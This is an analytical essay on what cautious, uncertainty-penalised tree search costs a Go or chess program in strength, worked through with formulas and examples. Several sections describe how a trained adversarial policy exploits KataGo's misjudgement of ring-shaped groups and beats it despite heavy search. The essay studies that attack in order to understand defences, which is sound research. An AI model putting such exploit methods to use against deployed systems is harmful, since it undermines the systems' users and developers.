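# What risk-averse search costs in playing strength

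## Tree search, evaluator errors and cautious play

Programs for Go, chess and similar games look ahead through many possible continuations, score the resulting positions, and normally play the move that comes out best on average. Risk-averse search methods mark some moves down, either because their outcomes vary a lot or because their scores may be wrong.

The reason to consider cautious search in Go is a weakness found in KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019 and that plays far above human level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that was trained to play KataGo and beat it in more than 97% of games, but that loses to human amateurs. It wins by steering play into a kind of position that KataGo's neural network misjudges. A cautious search might avoid such positions, but it might also reject good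 moves in ordinary games. How much strength does a program lose by playing cautiously against opponents who are simply trying to play well? Does cautious play give opponents new weaknesses to exploit? And would developers who compete on strength keep a cautious search?

### How the search works

KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one position at a time. A neural network guides the search with two outputs. The policy output gives each possible next move a probability, which roughly forecasts what a long search would prefer. The value output estimates the chance of winning from the position, and in this role the network serves as the evaluator. The network is trained on games KataGo plays against itself, which moves the policy output towards the moves the search chose and the value output towards the games'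 results.

One pass of the search is a visit, and it begins with selection. Starting from the root, the search walks down the tree, and at each position x where the program is to move it goes to the move c with the largest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the evaluator's scores for c and all positions below it in the tree, π(c) is the policy probability of c, S is the number of positions in a branch, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have scored well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the opponent is to move, the search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the smallest total, since the opponent plays for the opposite result.

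Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has 80 of them, an average of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.5, so its total is about 0.66. Move B has 20 visits, an average of 0.58 and a probability of 0.2, and its total is about 0.68. The search visits B next, although A has the higher average.

The walk ends when it reaches a position outside the tree. The search adds that position to the tree (expansion), and the network scores it (evaluation). If the game is over there, the search uses the actual result instead. It then includes this value in the average of every position on the path back to the root (backup). When the visits run out, the program picks its final move at random, with probabilities proportional to S(c) raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. Move A above would have an 80% chance with τ at 1 and about 94% with τ at 0.5. The final choice therefore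 depends directly on visit counts, and the averages affect it only by influencing where the visits went.

### Measuring strength

Elo ratings measure playing strength on a single scale. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. This is about 64% for a 100-point lead and about 76% for a 200-point lead.

Wang and colleagues found that the Elo ratings of KataGo networks rise roughly with the logarithm of the visit count. They estimated that the network they attacked was rated about 2740 with no search, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, they put it at 4500, over 600 points above the top human of the time. For an older KataGo network, they extrapolated a gain of about 834 points from a fifty-fold increase in visits. At that rate, a program that lost 100 points to caution would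 need about 60% more visits to recover them.

But a single scale assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion should also beat the people the champion beats. The attack on KataGo badly violates that assumption.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

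The adversary built by Wang and colleagues is also a tree-search program, with its own small network. It trained only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. Wherever its search had to predict KataGo's reply, it drew a move from KataGo's policy output. This requires being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to the network's weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger versions, then to more visits, as the adversary's win rate rose. An initial adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and ran the training again, which produced the cyclic adversary using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

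The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a ring. The adversary then encircles the ring from outside, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo passes up many chances to save its stones, and the adversary captures the whole ring. In one game that a Go expert on the team analyzed, KataGo put its winning chances above 90% before move 10. The adversary started setting up the bait at move 20, began the encirclement around move 74, and closed the last escape at move 189. Until then, a person with a few months' experience might have found a saving move. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often a single move before the capture.

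Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on the online server KGS. The adversary generally plays poorly, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, during a month on the same server. Yet it scored 97.3% over 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which the Elo formula would predict for a player about 620 points stronger than KataGo.

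More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo with no search, 82% of 50 games against a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games against ten million. With only 50 games, the margin of error is wide (roughly 58% to 84% for the last figure), but the downward trend is clear enough. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's developers have since added cyclic positions to its training, but *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR AI, reports that newly trained adversaries also beat the defended networks.

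### Errors that average out and errors that stay

More search helps only so far because averaging reduces only part of the error in an evaluator's scores. That part behaves like noise, a little high in one position and a little low in the next. If a single score is typically off by σ, the average of n independent scores is typically off by σ/√n, so a hundred visits would cut an error of 0.10 to 0.01.

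But every score in the tree comes from the same network. If any two of its errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and this never falls below σ√ρ, however many visits the search makes. With ρ at 0.5, a hundred visits reduce the 0.10 only to 0.071, and a million visits leave it practically there.

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) designed the method in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* around this problem. They study programs of KataGo's general type and do not assume that errors from different visits cancel. Their bound on a move's uncertainty is the average of the uncertainties (measured as standard deviations) of the visits below it, which does not shrink merely because visits accumulate. They warn that search may lead to arbitrarily bad actions where the learned model is inaccurate.

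KataGo's misjudgement of rings looks like one of these built-in errors. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards that differ by one or two stones. The ring is closed on one board and broken on the other, but the best move and the safety of every group are the same on both. Many versions of KataGo's network scored the two boards very differently. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are rare in normal play.

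Extra visits can overcome a built-in error if the search goes deep enough to reach positions that the evaluator scores correctly, such as those right around the capture. The team tested ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a correct move first in eight of them. But the adversary can set traps that take more moves to play out. In a sample of its wins over KataGo at low visit counts, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 moves in wins over KataGo at ten million visits. The team also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

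### Two kinds of caution

Risk aversion is a preference for a smaller spread of outcomes, even at a lower average score. Suppose a chess player knows that a line has a 55% chance of winning and a 45% chance of losing. A player who takes a certain draw instead, worth half a point, gives up 0.05 of a point on average.

An uncertainty-averse program penalizes moves whose estimated values are less reliable. Suppose it scores one move at 0.60 with a typical error of 0.10, and another at 0.58 with a typical error of 0.02. If it subtracts one typical error from each score, it gets 0.50 and 0.56, so it plays the second move. An estimate minus some multiple of its error is called a lower confidence bound (LCB).

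Uncertainty about who will win differs from uncertainty about whether the evaluator's estimate is right, and the difference matters more than usual in Go. Go has no draws under most rule settings, so a player who wants to win should choose the move with the higher probability of winning. Risk aversion can still apply to the margin of victory, but not to the result itself. An estimated win probability of 0.60 already reflects uncertainty about who will win, but the estimate itself may be wrong, and the cyclic attack exploits this kind of error. KataGo's estimate was above 99% right up to the collapse, so any measure of the spread between winning and losing would have shown almost no risk.

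So protection would have to come from an error estimate that rises in strange positions, and it isn't clear that a program can get one. An estimate learned from the same games as the evaluator may share its blind spot. Because their learned uncertainty estimate may be unreliable outside the training data, Oren and colleagues also measure how novel a position is. Nearly every position past the opening is new in some detail, so this would help against the cyclic attack only if the measure rated a ring of stones as more novel than ordinary positions.

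Cautious play can also help a program that does not estimate its own errors. While the adversary of Wang and colleagues was learning to beat strong versions of KataGo, its win rate against one early, weak version fell. The team's expert thought that this version was no better at recognising the trap, but that it made more defensive moves when far ahead, whether or not they were needed, and some of them happened to save the group. This hypothesis comes from reading a sample of games, and the adversary still won some of those games. The researchers raise a similar doubt about their results on search, since a program with more visits might resist the attack partly because it builds fewer rings, without judging them any better.

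### Where caution can enter the search

A program with some measure of doubt can apply it at four points.

The earliest point at which the program can apply a penalty is the leaf score, the number the evaluator gives a new position, before that score is passed up the tree. A post in *On the accuracy of winrates*, a thread on a Go forum, mentions this option and the alternative of giving the doubtful visit less weight. A penalty always makes the line look worse, whereas a lower weight makes the other visits count for more and can move the average either way.

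A search can also account for risk at backup. Oren and colleagues store an estimated variance with each leaf's value and carry both up the tree, so every move ends up with an average and a separate measure of its uncertainty. The program can then set the weight of that uncertainty later, which it can't do once a penalty at the leaf has combined the two.

They use the figure to select moves inside the tree, replacing the average V in the selection rule with V + βσ, where σ is the move's uncertainty. A positive β steers the search towards uncertain moves, and a negative β steers it away. They propose a negative β for more conservative estimates, but their experiments, in which programs wrote short pieces of code and searched for a distant reward on a grid, tested a positive β for exploration. The experiments therefore don't show how much playing strength a negative β would sacrifice. Their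 setting also has no opponent. In a two-player game, the designer must decide how the search models the other side's turn. It can assume that the opponent will head for positions where the program's estimate is uncertain, as an adversary would, or that the opponent will avoid them too.

The last place to apply caution is the choice of which move to play. The search runs as usual, but the program then picks the move with the best lower confidence bound instead of the most visited one. Some Go engines already do a version of this. It is the smallest of the four changes, and it leaves the search tree unchanged.

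Changing how a search selects moves to explore can force a change in how it chooses the final move. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) addresses a different kind of uncertainty, about how much of the tree below a move remains unexplored. Its method gives each new leaf a number between 0 and 1, backs that number up the tree, and uses it to scale the exploration term in selection. It also chooses the final move by highest average value instead of visit count. A cautious selection rule in a program like KataGo would make visit counts a less reliable guide to the final move too, because a move could have few visits either because it scored badly or because the penalty kept the search from finding out whether it was good.

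## What a penalty on uncertain moves gives up

A penalty can hurt a player only when it changes the player's move. Even then, the player's own estimates limit how large the loss can be.

### A limit on the estimated loss

Let every legal move have an estimated value m and an estimated error s. A cautious player chooses the move with the largest lower confidence bound (LCB), m − k·s, where k sets the degree of caution. With k at 0, the player takes the best-looking move, which we can call g. Call the cautious player's choice c. Since c came out on top after the penalty,

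m(c) − k·s(c) ≥ m(g) − k·s(g)

and moving the terms around gives

m(g) − m(c) ≤ k · (s(g) − s(c))

The left side is the estimated value the player gives up. It can't be negative, because g has the highest estimate. The cautious choice therefore never has a larger error than g. If all moves have the same error, the right side is zero. The penalty then lowers every score by the same amount, and the player gives up nothing however large k is.

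Suppose move A has an estimate of 0.60 with an error of 0.10, and move B has an estimate of 0.57 with an error of 0.02. With k at 1, the penalized scores are 0.50 and 0.55, so the player chooses B and gives up 0.03 in estimated value, well under the limit of 0.08. The player switches from A to B when k passes 0.375. Raising k further gives up nothing more until a third move, with a lower estimate and an even smaller error, overtakes B. The loss in a given position therefore rises in steps as k increases.

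If the estimates are right, a player who gives up 0.03 once per game scores 47% instead of 50% against an equal opponent, a loss of about 21 Elo points. Ten such choices per game would lower the score to 20%, a loss of about 240 points. The losses can be added because of the performance-difference lemma, a standard result that appears in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). Under this lemma, the expected result against a fixed opponent falls short of the best possible by the sum of the true losses on each move. A small sacrifice therefore matters a good deal if the program makes it often. How often it does so depends on how much the errors of its top few moves differ.

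### The optimizer's curse

But 0.03 is only the estimated loss. The true loss depends on the true values of the two moves, and the move with the highest score tends to be worse than its score suggests. A move can rank first because it is good or because the error in its score happened to be favourable, so top-ranked moves are more likely than others to have favourable errors. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

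*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple case in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Their estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks slowly as the differences grow. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures for three options. When their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 (originally published as 0.22), and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

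Errors shared equally by every move do not affect the choice between them. If a network overrates every move in a position by 0.05, the order of the moves stays the same. The curse comes from errors that differ between moves, so a program that badly misjudges a position can still choose well if it misjudges every move by the same amount.

A search tree repeats the selection at every level. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses decision trees that mix choices with chance events, where taking the best estimate at each choice makes the whole tree look too valuable. In a two-player game, the search favours moves that the evaluator overrates at the program's turns, while at the opponent's turns it favours replies after which the evaluator underrates the program's chances. These two biases partly cancel, but there is no reason for them to be equal.

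According to the same post, the curse inflates the chosen move's estimate but doesn't make the move a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) also treats estimating a winner's value and picking the right winner as separate goals that can need different corrections. If all the estimates are equally reliable, their errors are independent, and nothing else distinguishes the moves in advance, the move with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though on average it will turn out worse than estimated. Caution can improve the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

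### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Suppose the true values of the candidate moves are scattered around an average μ with a standard deviation of d, and that both the true values and the errors follow bell curves. Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value of a move as

μ + d² / (d² + s²) · (m − μ)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and the noisier an estimate is, the smaller the fraction and the closer the estimate moves to the average. *SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to measured gains from changes to a language model's instructions. The true gains averaged about 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%, and a typical measurement error was 3.05%. At that error the fraction is about 0.28, so the formula removes nearly three quarters of a change's apparent lead over the average.

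Suppose that μ is 0.50 and d is 0.05 in the earlier example of moves A and B. Move A keeps 20% of its lead over the average and drops from 0.60 to 0.52. Move B keeps 86% and drops from 0.57 to 0.56. The cautious player, who appeared to give up 0.03 by taking B, gains 0.04 on average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank moves by these shrunken values, which works if μ and d are right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested this on 10,000 simulated experiments, keeping only those with a statistically significant result. The raw estimates in those experiments were too high, but the shrunken ones were right on average. However, the simulation assumed the same average and spread that had generated the data. Ben-Haim asks where a real decision-maker would get these distributions. A Go program could compare its quick scores with the results of much longer searches,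 but those searches use the same evaluator and share its blind spots.

A penalty of k·s is only a rough substitute for shrinkage. It lowers every uncertain estimate, whereas shrinkage raises those below average. If move A scores 0.50 and move B scores 0.45, the shrunken values are 0.50 and about 0.46, so A is better. The penalized scores are 0.40 and 0.43, so the cautious player wrongly takes B.

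These mistakes can outweigh the gains. Suppose many positions each offer two moves, one with an error of 0.10 and the other with an error of 0.02, and all true values come from the distribution above. A player who takes the higher estimate gets an average true value of 0.516, and one who takes the higher shrunken value gets 0.521. A player who subtracts k·s with k = 1 gets 0.513, slightly less than the player who ignores uncertainty and takes the higher estimate.

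### When the penalty helps

The penalty does better when a position offers many uncertain moves, because at least one of them will probably look good by chance. Suppose ten moves each have a true value of 0.50 and estimation errors of 0.10, and the player knows that a quiet move is worth 0.55. A player who takes the highest estimate passes over the quiet move 97% of the time and averages a true value of 0.501. The average rises to 0.525 with k at 1 and 0.547 with k at 2. The player with k at 2 therefore gains almost 0.05 per decision in true value, even though the moves it chooses have estimates about 0.09 lower on average.

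In the opposite case, the ten uncertain moves are worth 0.55 and the quiet move 0.50. A player who takes the highest estimate now averages 0.550, while a penalty with k = 2 lowers the average to 0.525. The penalty helps if the uncertain moves are mostly worse than the reliable ones and hurts if they are mostly better.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies this trade-off for a player who has a fixed number of noisy observations of each option and must pick one. Each rule it considers scores an option by its average plus a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of that option, and picks the highest score. A negative multiple gives a lower confidence bound (LCB), zero gives the plain average, and a positive multiple favours uncertain options. Within a certain range of multiples, all these rules have nearly the same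 worst-case loss, but they differ a great deal in individual cases, and no rule can be close to the best in every case.

In simulations with 100 options, LCB did best when the data contained many observations of one good option and few of the rest. It lost to the rule that favours uncertainty when the good options had few observations. With two options, each rule was best in half the cases. When chance decided which options had plenty of data, LCB became the best rule in nearly all cases as the number of options grew.

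Tree search in Go usually resembles the case that suits LCB, since it spends most of its visits on moves that look good. This may be part of why the rule works for the final choice of move in engines such as KataGo. The exception is a strong move to which the policy output gives a low probability. Such a move gets few visits, so a penalty based on visit counts makes the program even less likely to play it. The penalty also doesn't help against the cyclic attack, because the 1/√n term is tiny after thousands of visits to a misjudged ring.

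An LCB player's caution does guarantee a limit on its loss. Suppose every true value lies within k·s of its estimate, and let b be the move that is truly best. The chosen move c is worth at least m(c) − k·s(c). Because the player picks the move with the highest lower bound, this is at least m(b) − k·s(b), which is at least the true value of b minus 2k·s(b). The player therefore loses at most 2k·s(b), so only the uncertainty of the best move matters. A player who takes the move g with the highest estimate can lose up to k·s(b) + k·s(g), which is not a useful limit if g is very uncertain. If B is the better of the two moves in the earlier example and k is 1, the limits are 0.04 for the LCB player and 0.12 for the other.

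But the guarantee depends on accurate error estimates. If KataGo puts its chance of winning at 0.99 in a lost position, k·s must be at least 0.99 there for the guarantee to hold.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a penalty that would have helped, from a search through the steps of a mathematical solution. The scoring network gave a wrong step 0.85 and a correct one 0.76. Over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, the wrong step's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18, against 0.03 for the correct step. An LCB with k above roughly 0.6 would have chosen correctly. This is a single case, picked to illustrate the problem, and the paper's own method evaluates promising but uncertain steps again instead of penalizing them. A game program with visits to spare could do the same, to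 avoid rejecting a good move only because it has searched that move too little.

### Risk aversion when there is only winning and losing

Risk aversion, unlike the penalty k·s, has almost no effect in a game without draws. Let a player assign a utility u to each result and choose the move with the highest expected utility. For a move that wins with probability p, this is

p · u(win) + (1 − p) · u(loss) = u(loss) + p · (u(win) − u(loss))

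The bracket is positive for any player who prefers winning to losing, so expected utility rises with p. Every such player therefore ranks moves by their probability of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

This holds even when p is uncertain. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the chance of winning is 0.6, and the player should treat the move like one with a known chance of 0.6. No amount of risk aversion about the result can justify subtracting k·s from a win probability. The subtraction makes sense as a crude form of shrinkage, or for a player who dislikes uncertainty itself. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out axioms for this dislike in 1989, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

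Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes (τ no longer stands for the search temperature). It leads to a similar result, although it isn't an expected utility. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to guide a tree search in problems with chance events, and compares a sure payoff of 5 with an even chance of 10 or 0. The averages are equal, but for small τ the CVaR is 5 for the sure payoff and 0 for the gamble.

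Now count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A share 1 − p of the outcomes are losses. If that share is at least τ, the worst fraction consists entirely of losses and the CVaR is 0. Otherwise, the worst fraction contains all the losses and enough wins to fill it up, a share of τ − (1 − p). Dividing by τ gives

CVaR = max(0, (p − (1 − τ)) / τ)

With τ at 0.25, a move that wins 90% of the time has a value of 0.6, one that wins 80% of the time has 0.2, and any that wins 75% of the time or less has zero. CVaR never ranks a less likely win above a more likely one, but it gives them the same value when the position isn't already favourable. In an even game, a blunder that cuts the winning chance from 50% to 10% leaves the value at zero. A program that breaks ties by p plays exactly as an ordinary program would, but one that breaks them at random could play hopelessly from the first move.

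A program could instead compute the CVaR of the evaluator's scores for the positions searched after a move. But Go involves no chance, so the spread of these scores reflects the different continuations the search tried and the evaluator's errors. A sharp move with one winning follow-up and many losing ones would look risky, even though the program can play the winning one.

### Draws and point margins

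When draws are possible, risk aversion can change how moves are ranked. Suppose one move leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 40% and a loss 20%, while another leads to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40%. If a draw is worth half a point, both have an expected score of 0.60. At τ = 0.5, the CVaR is 0.30 for the first move and 0.20 for the second.

This preference lowers a player's Elo rating because Elo counts a draw as exactly half a win. Suppose a player values a draw at 0.7 of a win. It will take a certain draw over any win-or-lose gamble with less than a 70% chance of winning, so it may give up almost 0.2 of a point in a single decision. That may be the right choice when a draw is enough to win the title, but it still lowers the player's expected rating.

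If a program evaluates moves by point margin, risk aversion can raise or lower its win rate, depending on who is ahead. Suppose it can win by one point for certain, or choose a line that wins by 30 points 90% of the time and loses by five points otherwise. The second line wins by 26.5 points on average, so a program that maximizes the average margin chooses it and loses a tenth of the time. A sufficiently risk-averse program takes the certain win. When the program is behind, the same risk aversion lowers its chance of winning. Given a choice between a certain loss by half a point and a line that wins by one point 30% of the time and loses by 20 points otherwise, a risk-averse program takes the certain loss.

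### Penalties that add up with depth

A program can subtract its penalty once, at the leaf, or again each time it passes a value up the tree. Jin, Yang and Wang introduced a repeated version in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), for programs that learn from a fixed set of records and can't collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is

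Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + average of V over the positions that may follow − Γ(x, a)

Here Q is the value of action a in position x, r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the next position, and Γ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. V includes the penalties from all later steps, so the value at the root of the search tree includes the sum of the penalties for every move in the line.

A penalty of 0.01 per level lowers the value of a five-move line by 0.05 and of a 25-move line by 0.25. The earlier limit on the estimated loss still holds if k·s stands for the total penalty, but equal doubt about each position no longer makes that loss zero. The program will prefer short plans to long ones. For instance, it would undervalue a ladder, a chase that can run right across a Go board with almost every reply forced. Tree search makes this worse because it reads most deeply into the moves it rates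 highest, and the more visits a move gets, the more penalties it collects.

Adding up penalties also exaggerates the error if the errors are independent. Over 16 steps, independent errors of size s combine to 4s, while the penalties add up to 16s, which would be correct if the errors all pointed the same way. Research on learning from fixed records has found a similar excess. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) reports that a plain version of the method has a guarantee that scales with the fourth power of the number of steps, while the best possible guarantee scales with the third. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the simple penalty "overly pessimistic" and describes one that depends on the variance at each step.

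There is a more basic reason to doubt the repeated penalty in Go. Jin, Yang and Wang's programs have to estimate what each action leads to, so every step adds uncertainty. A Go program can work out the result of each move exactly from the rules, and its uncertainty comes from the evaluator's score at the leaf. Subtracting the penalty once, at the leaf, fits the source of the error better.

CVaR has a similar problem. Trinh and colleagues note that applying CVaR at every step of the search gives a different result from applying it to the final total. Suppose a player gains or loses one point at each of four steps, with equal chances, and τ is 0.5. Applied at every step, CVaR assumes a loss each time and gives −4. Applied to the final total, it averages the worst half of outcomes and gives −1.5. With 16 steps, the figures are −16 and about −3.1.

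### Whose uncertainty counts against whom

How much playing strength a program loses through caution also depends on how its search expects the opponent to treat uncertain positions. Suppose the program can play a move X, to which the opponent has two replies. The program's winning chance is 0.55 with an error of 0.02 after the first reply, and 0.60 with an error of 0.15 after the second. An ordinary opponent with the same estimates chooses the first reply, since it leaves the program with the lower winning chance.

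Suppose k is 1 and the search assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest value for the program after the penalty. The replies are then worth 0.53 and 0.45, so the search predicts the second and values X at 0.45. If the search instead assumes that the opponent is cautious too, it adds the errors, because a high value is bad for the opponent. The replies become 0.57 and 0.75, so the search predicts the first and values X at 0.53, after the program's own penalty. Suppose the program also has a move Y that leads with certainty to a winning chance of 0.50. The program plays X under the second assumption but Y under the first, which gives up 0.05 in winning chance against an ordinary opponent.

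Methods for learning two-player games from fixed records keep two sets of value estimates. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) lowers the estimates for the player who wants a high value, raises them for the player who wants a low one, and solves the two resulting games separately. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) does much the same. Both methods take each player's strategy from the game in which uncertainty favors the other side, so they prepare for an opponent who exploits it. This is safer against an adversary, but it penalizes the program for every uncertain position the opponent could reach, including those an ordinary opponent would avoid.

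A programmer can also cancel the penalty by accident. Many game programs store each value from the viewpoint of the player to move and flip its sign at every level. If such a program subtracts the same penalty at each level, the penalties alternate in sign as values pass up the search tree. After an even number of levels they cancel, and the program plays as if it had no penalty.

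## Whether a player that is hard to exploit must be weaker

The losses in the examples so far come from particular penalties, and a better rule might avoid many of them. But if being hard to exploit always conflicts with playing well, every method will weaken the program somewhat. Whether they conflict depends on the rules of the game and on how close the program can come to perfect play.

### Accuracy and robustness in image recognition

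Researchers have long argued about a similar conflict in neural networks that classify images. A network's accuracy is the share of new images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker changes each image in the most harmful way, within a small limit per pixel. Training a network to resist such attacks usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

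In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Each example is a list of numbers from class +1 or class −1. The first number matches the class 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. The others are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1. With 10,000 noisy numbers and a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but their average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the first number.

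Now suppose an attacker can shift every number by 0.06. This makes the noisy numbers look exactly as they would for the other class, so the classifier that uses their average is wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the first number is still right 95% of the time, because 0.06 is too small to turn +1 into −1.

No classifier can do well on both unaltered and attacked examples, however much training data it has. In most attacked examples, the first number points to the true class and the noisy numbers point to the other class. But an unaltered example from the other class looks the same if its first number is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. This combination occurs in 95% of attacked examples and 5% of unaltered ones, a ratio of 19 to 1, so the robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered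 examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images don't overlap like this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, training images with different labels are at least 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. If the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, the altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is right on every image, attacked or not.

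But building this classifier requires knowing where all the possible images of each class lie, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained did lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy and 0% under attack, while one method of training for robustness gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Part of the loss came from overfitting. On images of house numbers, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised another robust method's accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. Ordinary training with dropout still had the highest accuracy, at 96.7%.

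Later work also traces the difficulty to learning. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses how much training data a network needs before its robustness carries over to new images. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the difficulty to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label only under familiar conditions. Discouraging the use of shortcuts makes a network more robust but often less accurate under those conditions.

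### Perfect play in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences against the cyclic attack. They write that Go is "inherently adversarial and zero-sum" (one player's gain is the other's loss) and has "no fundamental trade-off between clean and robust accuracy".

A two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result each side can guarantee whatever the other does. A player's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that value against its worst possible opponent. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

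Go also lacks the overlap that causes the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task. The program sees the whole board, and every position has one correct result under perfect play. An adversary can lead the program into a position it misjudges, but can't make a lost position identical to a won one.

Still, zero exploitability doesn't guarantee good results against weak opponents. If draws are impossible, perfect play from the empty board wins for one colour. A player could play perfectly with that colour and resign at once with the other. No opponent can do better against it than against any other perfect player, so its exploitability is zero. Yet if the players alternate colours, it scores only 50% against a beginner. KataGo is exploitable, but it would beat a beginner practically every time with either colour.

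A perfect player doesn't have to give up those games, though. In a won position, it can play a winning move and be certain to win. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so the player can safely choose the move that its opponent is most likely to answer badly. If it knows the opponent's habits, it wins as often as any player could against that opponent, and its exploitability is still zero.

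So Tseng and colleagues are right about perfect players, but the fact that Go is zero-sum isn't enough to explain why. Poker is also zero-sum, yet its players often have to choose between safety and larger winnings. Go doesn't have this conflict because nothing is hidden and there are only two possible results.

### Draws and contempt

Chess also has no hidden information, but draws are enough to restore the conflict between being hard to exploit and scoring well against weaker opponents. In a position that is drawn with perfect play, a risky move might lose to the best reply but win against most weaker opponents. A player who chooses it scores half a point less against an opponent who finds that reply, but scores better against weak ones.

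Chess programmers call a setting that encourages such choices "contempt." A simple version counts a draw as less than half a point when the program compares moves. The player in the earlier example did the opposite by valuing a draw at 0.7 of a win.

Suppose a program has learned from games against itself, so its estimates are for play against an equal opponent. A quiet line wins 10% of the time, draws 80% and loses 10%, for an expected score of 0.50. A sharp line wins 35%, draws 25% and loses 40%, for an expected score of 0.475. The program normally plays the quiet line. If it counts a draw as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the scores become 0.42 and 0.45, so it plays the sharp line. Against an equal opponent, this gives up 0.025 of a point, or about 17 Elo points if it happens once a game.

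Against a weaker opponent, the quiet line might win 25% of the time, draw 72% and lose 3%, for a score of 0.61. The sharp line might win 65%, draw 15% and lose 20%, for 0.725. The same contempt setting would then gain 0.115 of a point, about as much as playing 90 Elo points better. It would raise the program's average score if fewer than about 82% of its games were against equals. The same player can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on who else is in the tournament.

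### The exchange in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that the whole trade-off can be worked out by hand. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but only breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 per round against this opponent, but loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1.

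One compromise is to toss a biased coin before each round, playing paper on heads and choosing at random on tails. If heads comes up a third of the time, the player wins 0.083 per round and has an exploitability of 0.333. The player can win more at the same exploitability by playing scissors, the worst move against this opponent, less often and paper more often, while keeping rock at one third for as long as possible.

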